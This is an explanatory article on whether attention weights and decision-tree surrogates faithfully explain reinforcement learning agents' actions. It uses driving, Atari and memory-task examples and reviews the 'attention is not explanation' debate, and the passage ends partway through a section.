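# Attention weights and decision trees as explanations of reinforcement learning agents

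## What would it take to explain an agent's action?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Such agents play some games at a superhuman level and control complex physical systems. What they have learned is usually stored in a neural network, a large set of numbers used to turn a description of the situation into an action, and nobody can read those numbers like a set of instructions. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to account for these agents' actions. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus even on how to classify the methods.

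Attention weights and decision trees are two common kinds of explanation. Attention weights are numbers in some networks that set how much each part of the input counts, and displaying them is meant to show where the agent "looked". A decision tree is a flowchart of simple tests ending in an action, and it can imitate the agent and serve as a readable substitute. Whether either explains an action depends on what a person wants to know about it.

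### The agent, its policy and its reward

At each time step the agent receives a state, a list of numbers that describes its situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the total reward that the agent collects in an episode (one run from start to finish). Later rewards usually count for less. From time step t onwards the return is

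G(t) = R(t+1) + γ·R(t+2) + γ²·R(t+3) + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return to expect after taking that action and following the policy from then on.

Wan, Li and Kusari (2024), in *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, trained an agent of this kind to drive on a simulated highway. Its input describes its own car and six neighbours, which are the nearest cars ahead and behind in its own lane and in the lanes to the left and right. Each vehicle is described by five numbers (whether it is present, its position along and across the road, and its speed in both directions). The agent controls throttle and steering, and its reward combines speed, lane position, gentle steering and distance to the car in front. More recent driving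 agents take in much more information. The one in *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) processes 280 input elements, including road geometry, traffic lights and points along the planned route.

Suppose a simpler agent receives the distance and speed of several vehicles and can brake, hold its speed, or accelerate. It earns a reward of 1 for each step at the desired speed, 0.5 for a step of braking, and nothing after a crash. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The car ahead is slowing down. If accelerating earns 1 and then ends in a crash, its Q-value is 1. Braking, followed by two steps at the desired speed, gives 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.21 over the same three steps. Accelerating has the higher immediate reward, so braking is better only because of the rewards that come later.

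A deterministic policy gives one action per state, often the one with the highest Q-value. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability, and the agent samples from these. A driving agent might have probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.25 for holding its speed and 0.05 for accelerating. An explanation of its braking then has to account for the 0.7, because on another draw the same car in the same traffic could have held its speed.

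### Three questions and the evidence for each

A passenger who asks why a self-driving car braked could be asking at least three questions: what the braking depended on, what the agent will do in different traffic, and what will happen as a result of braking here. Answering one may not answer the others, and each requires its own kind of evidence.

An ablation shows what an action depended on. The investigator removes or alters part of the input and checks whether the action changes. If the investigator speeds up the car ahead in the simulator and the agent still brakes, the braking did not depend on that car's speed, at least within the range tried.

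Removing an input is harder than altering it. Setting the speed of the car ahead to zero, for example, describes a stationary car rather than an unknown speed. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that an agent can't be expected to treat a placeholder as missing information unless its training included such placeholders. They propose averaging the policy's action probabilities over the states that the agent visits and that share the known values. This keeps the traffic realistic, but it can give credit to an input that the policy never uses if that input is correlated with one it does use. Drawing the missing values independently of the known ones avoids this problem but produces some combinations that could never occur.

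Beechey and colleagues illustrate the problem with a vehicle at a junction, where a road sign gives a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles). They imagine two agents that both turn right when they can read the whole sign. The table gives each agent's probability of turning right when part of the sign is missing.

| What the agent can read | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
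| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agent A uses only the direction on the sign, while agent B needs either the direction or the distance. Removing either item alone would not change agent B's action, so an investigator who tested them one at a time might conclude that the sign was irrelevant, even though agent B turns at random without it. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average the effect of adding an item over every order in which the items could be added. For agent A, the direction gets a value of 0.5 and the distance gets 0, while for agent B each item gets 0.25. The two agents can therefore take the same action in the same state for different reasons, and observing them at the junction will not reveal the difference.

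A prediction test checks whether an explanation shows what the agent will do in other states. Someone uses the explanation to predict the agent's actions in states that played no part in producing it, then compares the predictions with what the agent does. A computer can make the predictions from a decision tree, but people have to make them from a picture or a sentence. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing models, describes this as forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation, without access to the model, and try to reproduce its decision. The score needs a baseline for comparison. If the driving agent holds its speed in nine states out of ten, a person who always answers "hold" is right 90% of the time without using the explanation.

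Explaining what an action led to requires a record of outcomes. *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that keeps one for agents that divide radio capacity among different kinds of traffic in a mobile network. The system stores each action together with the network measurements that came after it, such as transmission rate. This record covers only the actions the agent took. To learn what would have happened if the car had held its speed, one must restart the simulator from the same state and force that action, or rely on the agent's Q-value, an estimate that may be wrong.

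Explaining what an action depends on does not explain its consequences. At the junction, both roads lead to the destination and are equally long, so the sign determines which way the vehicle turns but doesn't affect how far it travels. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey and colleagues made the general point that dividing a policy's decision among the input features explains the decision but not the agent's performance.

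### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use two common distinctions to sort explanations by where they come from and how much they cover. A built-in (or intrinsic) explanation comes with a model that people can understand directly, such as a small decision tree that is itself the policy. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, without changing the agent. A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the whole policy.

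A decision tree trained to imitate an agent's trained network is a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the agent. It gives a post-hoc, global explanation, and the path through it for one state gives a local explanation as well. The tree's fidelity is the share of tested states in which it picks the agent's action, so 940 matches in 1,000 states give a fidelity of 0.94. Milani and colleagues observe that even when fidelity is high, the reader gets an explanation of the approximation, not of the original policy. Attention weights are harder to classify. They look built-in because they are part of the network's computation, but the layers around them remain unreadable. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other.

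Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation reflects what the agent's decision depended on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing even if it is unfaithful or the model was wrong. Some authors use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness.

When the driving agent brakes, the explanation on the screen highlights the car in front, which has just slowed down. Any driver would find this plausible. But if cars in the left lane always slowed at the same moment as the car in front during training, the network could have come to rely on the left lane, and the explanation would be unfaithful. An ablation would expose this. The agent would fail to brake when only the car in front slowed, and would brake when only the left lane did. A passenger who trusted the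 highlight would wrongly expect the agent to brake in the first case.

A surrogate with excellent fidelity can fail in the same way. A tree that tests only the speed of the car in front would match this agent in nearly every state drawn from the training traffic, because there the two lanes slow together. Fidelity would prove faithfulness only if two models that make the same decisions must also reach them in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that much of the work on evaluation assumes this, and agents A and B at the junction show how the assumption can be false.

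Something close to the hypothetical case has occurred with the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known account, trained agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim for it. Saliency maps, which shade each part of the input by its estimated importance for the output, seem to support this account because the shading is strong around the tunnel. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the inference by shifting the bricks sideways and, in other trials, mirroring the ball, paddle and bricks together. If the shading reflected a learned habit of aiming at tunnels, it should have moved with the tunnel, but its pattern and intensity changed instead. The agent may still send the ball through tunnels, but the map was poor evidence that it aims at them. They also collected 46 claims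 from 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain agents. Only 3 of the claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence, and none of the 9 based on attention maps did.

An incorrect explanation does more harm when it is plausible, because people act on it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such an explanation may deceive users about why a model produced its output. Even if users perform better with an explanation than without it, the explanation may not be accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached them.

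Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, so they rely on indirect tests such as ablation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation always leaves something out, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to know in which states the explanation is faithful enough to rely on.

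### Why a driving agent is harder to explain than an image classifier

Much of the thinking above comes from work on classifiers, which label each input independently. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that a reinforcement learning agent is in its present state because of the action it took in the previous one, and that the reward may arrive only many actions later. The driving agent might brake now because braking puts it beside a gap in the left lane five seconds from now. Even a perfectly faithful display of what mattered in the present state can miss this reason. The dependence of each state on earlier actions also complicates ablation, because once an altered input has changed one action, the car is somewhere else on the road, and every later comparison is between two different situations.

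An agent may have several actions that are almost equally good, whereas a classifier usually has one right answer. If braking has a Q-value of 2.21 and holding has 2.20, a policy that always takes the best-rated action will brake, but a tiny change in the speed of a distant car could make it hold instead. An ablation would then identify the distant car as decisive. That is true of this choice, but a passenger would learn more from hearing that either action was fine. Fidelity also doesn't measure how much a difference in action matters. If a surrogate holds where the agent brakes, that counts as one error whether it lowers the return by 0.01 or causes a collision.

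The choice may also depend on memory. In many tasks the agent receives only part of the state, and researchers often use networks that carry information from one step to the next. Suppose a motorcycle disappears behind a truck and the agent brakes for it two seconds later. The motorcycle is not in the current input, so neither an attention map of that input nor a tree that uses only that input can explain the braking. Fiandrino and colleagues list dependence on past actions and states among the obstacles to explaining their network controllers, because the feedback makes it hard to tell cause from effect. When they trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict the controllers' actions, its accuracy ranged from about 19% to 59% across six configurations. Memory may not fully explain the errors, since each action also set several parameters at once.

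## How are attention weights read as explanations?

An attention mechanism is part of a neural network that blends many input elements into one summary. The elements might be regions of a screen, vehicles on a road or observations from earlier in an episode. Each element's attention weight is its share of the blend, and the network recomputes the weights at every time step. People read the elements with the largest weights as the agent's reasons for acting. How far this is justified depends on what the network does with the weights and on whether information can affect the action while bypassing the attention mechanism.

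### From queries and keys to a weighted sum

The network first computes two lists of numbers for each element, a key and a value vector. The key helps determine how much the element counts, and the value vector holds the content the element adds to the summary. A third list, the query, has the same length as each key. In the driving agent that Wan and colleagues trained, the query comes from the agent's own car and the keys come from all seven vehicles, including that car.

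To score an element, the network multiplies the query and the element's key number by number and adds up the results. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that are all positive and sum to 1. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For elements 1 to n, with query q, keys k and value vectors v:

score(i) = q · k(i)

weight(i) = exp(score(i)) / [exp(score(1)) + … + exp(score(n))]

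output = weight(1) · v(1) + … + weight(n) · v(n)

Wan and colleagues also divide each score by the square root of the key's length, because longer keys tend to give larger scores. The example below leaves this step out. It has three vehicles and a query of (2, 1).

| | Car ahead | Car in left lane | Car behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| exp(score) | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
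| Weight | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Value vector | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Weight × value vector | (0.67, 0) | (0, 0.24) | (0.09, 0.09) |

The car ahead scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. The three exponentials add up to 11.11, so its attention weight is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67. Adding the entries in the last row gives an output of (0.76, 0.33), and later layers turn those two numbers into an action. An attention display shows only the row of weights, without the value vectors or the later layers, so a passenger can't tell from it whether (0.76, 0.33) leads to braking or accelerating.

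The weights are shares of a fixed total, so if the network excluded the car behind from the calculation, the weight of the car ahead would rise from 0.67 to 0.73, although nothing about that car had changed. The network uses soft attention, in which softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every vehicle adds at least a little to the output.

Most attention agents run several copies of the calculation in parallel. Each copy, called a head, has its own queries, keys and value vectors, so it has its own weights. One head might put most of its weight on the car ahead while another spreads its weight over the whole road.

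### Attention over image regions

Some early tests of attention as a way to explain agents used video games. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 57 Atari games. A network processes each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 locations, and every location has a key and a value vector. Both vectors include a fixed code for the location's position, because a weighted sum would otherwise discard this information. Each of four attention heads reduces the grid to one output, called an answer.

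The agent forms its queries from its memory of the previous time step, before the new frame arrives. Mott and colleagues compare this to asking questions about the frame. A query can match content ("where is the ghost?"), position ("what is in the top left corner?") or a mixture. They also trained a version whose queries never changed on seven games. Its median score, on a scale where 100% is human performance, was 275%, against 541% for the full agent. It did worse than the full agent in six games and better in Seaquest, where enemies appear in a very regular pattern. The changing queries thus help the agent play, but a higher score doesn't show that people can interpret its attention weights correctly.

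The argument for reading attention weights as explanations is that, apart from the previous action and reward, the policy receives information about the game only through the four answers. Mott and colleagues call this a bottleneck and say that it allows "direct observation of the information used by the agent". They also see an advantage over saliency maps made by disturbing parts of the image, which can miss decisions that depend on something being absent. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the bright areas of the attention map run along the corridors ahead of the player, as if the agent were checking that no ghosts are there.

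Mott and colleagues use these maps to describe several strategies. In Space Invaders, two spots of high weight, which they call "trip-wires", follow the player's ship, one on each side. The agent dodges when a bullet crosses one of them. In Breakout, the weight is first spread around the ball and then narrows to a point on its path. The agent moves the paddle when the ball reaches that point. The weights and movements are recorded, but the idea of a trip-wire is the researchers' interpretation. They caution that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story".

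### Attention over surrounding vehicles

A weight on a vehicle is easier to name than a weight on a grid location, because a vehicle is already an object that a passenger would recognise. Wan and colleagues tried agents with one, two and four heads and analysed the two-head version, which collected the most reward in training. They state that high weights mark features that are important in the current observation and "decisive in generating the policy". They are therefore claiming that the weights identify what determined the action, which is the strongest claim about attention in any of these driving, gaming and navigation studies.

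Wan and colleagues support their interpretation of the attention weights with two kinds of plot. The first covers the ten seconds before each lane change and compares the weight on the leading vehicle in the target lane with that vehicle's distance. The weight was generally higher when the vehicle was closer, which they find reasonable because a closer vehicle brings a higher risk of collision. The second follows a single move from the right lane to the middle lane. The weight on the leading vehicle to the left rose as the agent prepared to move and peaked during the lane change, while the weight on the vehicle directly ahead fell.

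Both patterns match what a careful human driver would watch, which makes the explanation plausible. They also show that the weights change as the manoeuvre progresses. But neither plot shows that the agent would have steered differently if the vehicle on the left had been elsewhere, which is necessary to justify the word "decisive".

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree over whether attention explains a model's output, and accept that the weights alone are not enough to explain it. They therefore add Iterative Causal Discovery, a statistical method that looks for possible cause-and-effect links in data. The method linked the agent's car to vehicles in the lane the car was entering. But they applied it to the attention weights, so the links describe how the weights vary together. Showing that a vehicle influenced the steering would require an ablation.

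### Attention over past observations

Attention can also cover an agent's earlier observations, so it may help explain decisions that depend on memory, such as braking for a motorcycle that has disappeared behind a truck. Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022), in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that uses its last 50 observations to estimate the Q-value of each action. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector for each observation. It compares each query only with the keys of the same and earlier observations, so later observations cannot influence the result. Decision Transformers apply a similar mechanism to recorded experience.

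One of Esslinger and colleagues' test environments is a small grid in which the agent sees only the six cells in front of it. The colour of a beacon at one end indicates which of two flags at the other end the agent must reach. The beacon is out of sight by the time the agent gets to the flags, so it has to remember the colour. They plotted the attention weights from one episode, hiding any below 0.2 to keep the picture readable. At every step after the agent saw the green beacon, it gave that observation a high weight. They conclude that the agent had learned which observations matter for the task.

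In another episode, the agent needed the blue flag but could see only the green one. The attention weights were high on two earlier observations, one showing the blue beacon and the other the relative positions of the two flags. The agent then moved backwards towards the blue flag. A display of the current view alone could not have explained that move.

Esslinger and colleagues make a weaker claim than Wan and colleagues. They say the weights show which observations the agent finds most valuable, and add that the use of attention for explainability "is still being studied". Their environment also provides some evidence that does not depend on the weights. An agent that ignores the beacon can only guess between two flags, and the version without memory never succeeded more than half the time in any environment they tested. An agent that regularly reaches the right flag must therefore be using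 the beacon somehow. On a highway, nobody knows in advance which vehicle the right action depends on, so a similar plot of the weights would have much less independent evidence to support it.

The weights also show only part of how information moves through this network. The network has two attention layers, and each adds its input back to its output, so the latest observation can affect the Q-values without passing through the weighted sum. An older observation can affect them indirectly, by influencing a middle observation in the first layer, which then influences the latest observation in the second.

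### In what sense the explanation is post hoc

The agent computes its attention weights while choosing the action, whether or not anyone displays them. In the three-vehicle example, anyone with a copy of the network could check that the weight on the car ahead is 0.67. The statement "The agent braked because of the car ahead" is a post hoc explanation that a person adds, and it makes a further claim about what the action depended on.

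Researchers differ on what kind of explanation attention provides. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, exclude it from post-hoc explanation because the agent learns its attention during training. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places an attention-based Atari agent among methods that identify important features of the input, and keeps a separate category for policies that serve as their own explanation. Saulières reserves "intrinsic" for policies that people can interpret by design, such as a set of rules. By that definition, visible weights alone don't make an attention agent's policy intrinsic.

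Attention methods usually require retraining the agent, as Yang and colleagues point out, so they don't help explain an agent that already exists. Adding attention may also change how the agent acts. Wan and colleagues first trained a driving agent without attention, then trained attention agents to imitate it, and finally let them continue learning from rewards. Compared with the original agent, the attention agents generally got into more situations where a possible collision was less than a second away, so their weights cannot explain the original agent's driving.

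It is often unclear what an attention display is supposed to explain. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) reviewed the use of attention as explanation in language models. It found that the goal, often unstated, was usually to tell a developer which parts of the input were most relevant to a prediction. For that purpose, the paper recommends saliency methods, which are designed to measure relevance, and finds no compelling reason to use attention just because it supplies a number for each input. This criticism applies directly to the claim that a highly weighted vehicle was decisive. It applies less to using attention maps to form hypotheses about strategy, as with the trip-wires, provided that someone then tests those hypotheses.

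### When attention is the only route to the action

The best case for reading attention as explanation comes from agents that discard most of the input. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, trained such agents to drive a car around a track seen from above and to dodge fireballs in the game Doom. In both tasks, the agent shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels.

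Every patch has a query and a key, and softmax gives each patch a set of weights over all 529 patches. Tang and colleagues describe this as voting, with each patch dividing one vote among all the patches, itself included. The agent adds up the votes each patch receives and keeps the ten patches with the highest totals, without using value vectors or a weighted sum. The controller, a small network with a memory, receives only the coordinates of the ten patches' centres, 20 numbers in all, and chooses the action.

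Selecting a top ten is an all-or-nothing step, often called hard attention. The usual training methods don't handle it easily because they rely on small adjustments. Tang and colleagues instead used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variations of the agent and favours those that score well. The finished agent has only 3,667 adjustable numbers. It averaged 914 points on the driving task, where 900 counts as solving it, and 1,125 on the Doom task, where the threshold is 750.

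With this design, if a patch of grass beside the track changes color but the same ten patches still rank highest in the same order, the controller receives the same 20 numbers. If its memory is also the same, it must choose the same action. This follows from the design, so no experiment is needed to establish it. Soft attention provides no such guarantee, so Mott and colleagues had to check by ablation whether the many small weights in their agent mattered.

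The controller can drive using coordinates alone, without receiving the colour of a marker, because only certain kinds of patch get selected. The coordinates therefore indicate where those kinds of patch are. Tang and colleagues found that the patches with the most votes contained the red and white markers at the bends of the track and, in Doom, the fireballs. Patches with almost no votes were mostly featureless.

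The agent also performed well when Tang and colleagues changed parts of the scene irrelevant to the task. Its driving score fell from 914 to 866 when they altered the colours of the road and grass, to 900 when they added black bars at the sides of the screen, and to 898 when they added a red blob. Under the same changes, the score of an earlier agent that compresses the whole image fell from 901 to 655, 166 and 446. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose changes that suit attention-based methods, and that their agent might do no better than others if the important objects looked different.

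The guarantee that unselected patches cannot affect the action holds only while the selection stays the same, and all 529 patches vote on the selection. Suppose the tenth-ranked patch has 6.2 votes and the eleventh has 6.0. If a change to a patch of grass moves 0.3 of its vote from the tenth to the eleventh, the eleventh replaces the tenth and the controller receives a different coordinate. The grass has then affected the steering without being highlighted. The controller also has memory, so the action may depend on patches that were selected several frames ago and are no longer highlighted.

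The selection also doesn't show what the controller does with the ten coordinates. It may use three of them and ignore the rest. The display shades patches by their votes, but the controller receives only the coordinates in order of rank, so the brightest patch may not have the most effect on the steering. In Doom, the agent often selected the portrait of the player's face at the bottom of the screen, which has no obvious bearing on dodging fireballs. Tang and colleagues "suspect" that the controller used it as a fixed point for judging distances. This is plausible, but they report no test of it, such as moving the portrait to see whether the agent dodges less accurately.

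*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) replaces the square patches of earlier work with proto-objects, which are fewer and carry higher-level information. This may make it easier to say what the agent selected. But a controller that receives more information about each element can respond to more than the element's position, so there is more to explain about how it uses the selection.

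Even a strict selection of patches can mislead, as an experiment with random noise shows. Tang and colleagues replaced the background of the driving task with noise and trained new agents from scratch. These agents selected only patches of noise, yet they averaged 577 points with ten patches and 660 with twenty. Both scores are well short of a solution but far better than the −58 that an agent trained on the normal background scored with the noise. Tang and colleagues call this a "noise-avoiding policy", which suggests that the controller used the noise patches to locate the areas outside the road. If so, the steering depended on the road even though the display never highlighted it.

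## Why can a large attention weight mark something that did not drive the action?

An element's effect on the action depends on its value vector and the later layers as well as its attention weight. An element can therefore receive most of the attention weight but have very little effect on the action.

### A calculation with two vehicles

Suppose a driving agent gives one vehicle an attention weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2. It brakes if the score "brake minus accelerate" is above zero and accelerates if it is below. For simplicity, assume the layer after attention only multiplies and adds, so each vehicle's value vector contributes a number to that score. Before weighting, the first vehicle contributes 0.1 and the second contributes 3.0. The layer also adds a constant of −0.5.

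score = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 3.0 − 0.5 = 0.08 + 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.18

The agent brakes. An attention display would attribute the braking to the first vehicle, which has four times the attention weight of the second. Deleting each vehicle's contribution in turn leads to a different conclusion.

| Contributions in the sum | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Both vehicles | 0.18 | Brake |
| Second vehicle only | 0.10 | Brake |
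| First vehicle only | −0.42 | Accelerate |

The agent would have braked without the first vehicle but not without the second. Removing a vehicle leaves a total weight below 1, which never happens in normal operation. Raising the remaining weight to 1 does not change the actions. The score is then 2.5 with only the second vehicle and −0.4 with only the first.

### Why weight and effect differ

In this example, the cause is that the pushes differ in size. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much these differences matter in BERT, a widely used language model. They compared each attention weight with the length of the vector it multiplies. The lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average, so most differences were far smaller than in the example. In the most variable head, however, the longest vector was about 13 times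 as long as the shortest.

BERT gave large weights to a marker that only separates passages of text, but the marker's vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for this marker, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kobayashi and colleagues take this as support for the idea that a head gives weight to the marker when there is no useful information to collect. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head must assign weight even when none of its inputs are useful. If a driving agent had a head that responds to cars in the left lane, the same constraint would apply when that lane is empty, and a display might then highlight a vehicle that contributes almost nothing.

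*Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) makes the same point about a network that predicts driving actions. The opposite error is also possible, since *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that elements with low weights in the language model GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors. A common correction is to multiply each weight by the length of its value vector, as *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) does. This would identify the right vehicle in the example, but a long vector can still have little effect on the action. For example, a vector that mostly describes a vehicle's lane has little effect on braking if later layers use lane information only for steering.

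A second problem arises when layers before the attention layer mix information between elements. If an earlier layer has copied the second vehicle's speed into the first vehicle's entry, part of the weight on the first entry goes to information about the second vehicle, but the display still highlights the first. Mixing can even make the weights irrelevant. If it leaves both entries with a push of 0.68, the score is 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 for any two weights that add up to 1, so the agent would brake the same way if weights of 0.99 and 0.01 were swapped.

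Stacked attention layers routinely mix information in this way. Suppose the last layer gives the two entries weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but the layer before it built the first entry from 30% first vehicle and 70% second, and the second entry from 10% first vehicle and 90% second. Tracing the shares back gives the first vehicle 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26 and the second 0.74, which reverses the ranking suggested by the last layer's weights. Attention rollout traces shares through all the layers like this, but it still leaves out the value vectors. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), it averages each layer's weights with a term for information that passes straight through, and multiplies the results together.

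Using several attention heads creates a related difficulty, because a display has to show one head or combine them. If one head puts 0.9 on the first vehicle and 0.1 on the second, and another head does the reverse, their average is 0.5 for each vehicle. If the later layers do not use the first head's output, almost all the weight that could affect the action was on the second vehicle, but the average gives both vehicles the same weight.

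Some information bypasses attention. In the example, the constant of −0.5 could be a contribution from the agent's own speed, which reaches the last layer directly. If a higher speed changed it to −0.8, the score would fall from 0.18 to −0.12 and the agent would accelerate, even though the vehicles and attention weights were the same. Mott and colleagues' Atari agent has a small bypass of this kind for its previous action and reward. The attention weights add up to 1 however much the bypass contributes, so they cannot show that attention as a whole had little influence.

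Finally, a weight has no direction. Reverse the signs of the two pushes, so that both vehicles now favour accelerating, and keep everything else the same:

score = 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × (−3.0) − 0.5 = −0.08 − 0.60 − 0.50 = −1.18

The agent now accelerates, but the display still shows 0.8 and 0.2, because the weights depend only on the queries and keys. Even if the display correctly identified the most influential vehicle, it would not show whether that vehicle was a reason to brake or accelerate.

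### "Attention is not explanation"

In 2019, researchers publicly debated these problems in networks that classify text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied such networks, including ones that label film reviews as positive or negative. In their main design, a recurrent encoder reads the words in both directions and produces a vector for each word. Attention takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer converts that average into a probability. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, changing the weights should change the prediction.

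The permutation test kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The network gave one review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a high weight on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006. In many other texts, a single word also had a large weight but shuffling made little difference.

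Their adversarial test searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets of weights to about 0.69, and the search often came close to that maximum. For the film review, it found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" but produced essentially the same prediction.

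The two-vehicle example shows why it matters that the output was measured and not just the final label. Swapping the two vehicles' weights raises the score from 0.18 to 1.92. The agent still brakes, but the weights affected how strongly it favoured braking. The swap leaves the score unchanged only when both vehicles push the score equally, as in mixing.

Jain and Wallace also compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For film reviews, τ averaged about 0.37 with a recurrent encoder and about 0.65 with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. They suspected that agreement was lower with the recurrent encoder because it mixes information between words. Detecting diabetes from hospital records was an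 exception to the general pattern. A few words were strong evidence of a positive case, and changing the weights in those cases changed the prediction considerably.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how the encoder had computed those vectors. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the predicted class changed, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. For 84% to 90% of texts in their main recurrent models, neither deletion changed the class. This may partly reflect redundancy, since several sentences in a question about sport can each reveal the topic.

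Serrano and Smith then deleted vectors one at a time, in order of either attention weight or gradient, until the predicted class changed. The gradient measures how much the output responds to a change in the attention weight. For the two vehicles it would be 0.1 and 3.0, which correctly ranks the second vehicle first. In every model with an encoder, deleting by gradient was the faster method at least 1.6 times as often as deleting by weight. In models without an encoder, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance, a milder claim than Jain and Wallace's title.

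### The reply and its tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights in isolation from the model that learned them. Training adjusts the attention mechanism and the other layers together, so an outside search may find weights that the model would never produce. The search also treated each text separately. An average film review in the data has 179 words, and the search could adjust all 179 weights while keeping only one output steady, so its success is not surprising. They also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false. They did find the comparison with gradients convincing.

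"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. One replaced the learned weights with equal weights and retrained the network. Performance was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On one set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the network barely needed attention there and shuffling the weights could reveal little. For diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. For records without diabetes, the weights already varied considerably between these networks, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found less striking.

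A third test used the weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the learned weights were arbitrary, they should be no more useful to this network than equal weights.

| Weights given to the simple network | F1, diabetes | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the original attention network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
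| Learned by an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The adversarial network in the last row came from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete network to reproduce the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. This answers their own objection, because the new weights belong to a model that learned them. On film reviews, one such network reached an F1 of 0.905, about the same as the original, although its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69.

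That result supports Jain and Wallace more than the reply's title suggests, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights. Their best evidence against Jain and Wallace is the table, which shows that the learned weights pick out words that matter for the task, since a different network can use those weights. But the table does not show that the original network's prediction depended on those words, so the weights could be plausible without being faithful.

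### Attempts to settle the question

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explained why shuffling often has so little effect. They rewrote the classifier's output as a weighted sum of one score per word, as in the two-vehicle calculation, which let them check what the network would predict with all the weight on a single word. In one set of news articles, a single word gave the correct class a probability of 0.89 on average. The encoder had spread the answer across nearly all the word vectors, so it hardly mattered which of them had the weight.

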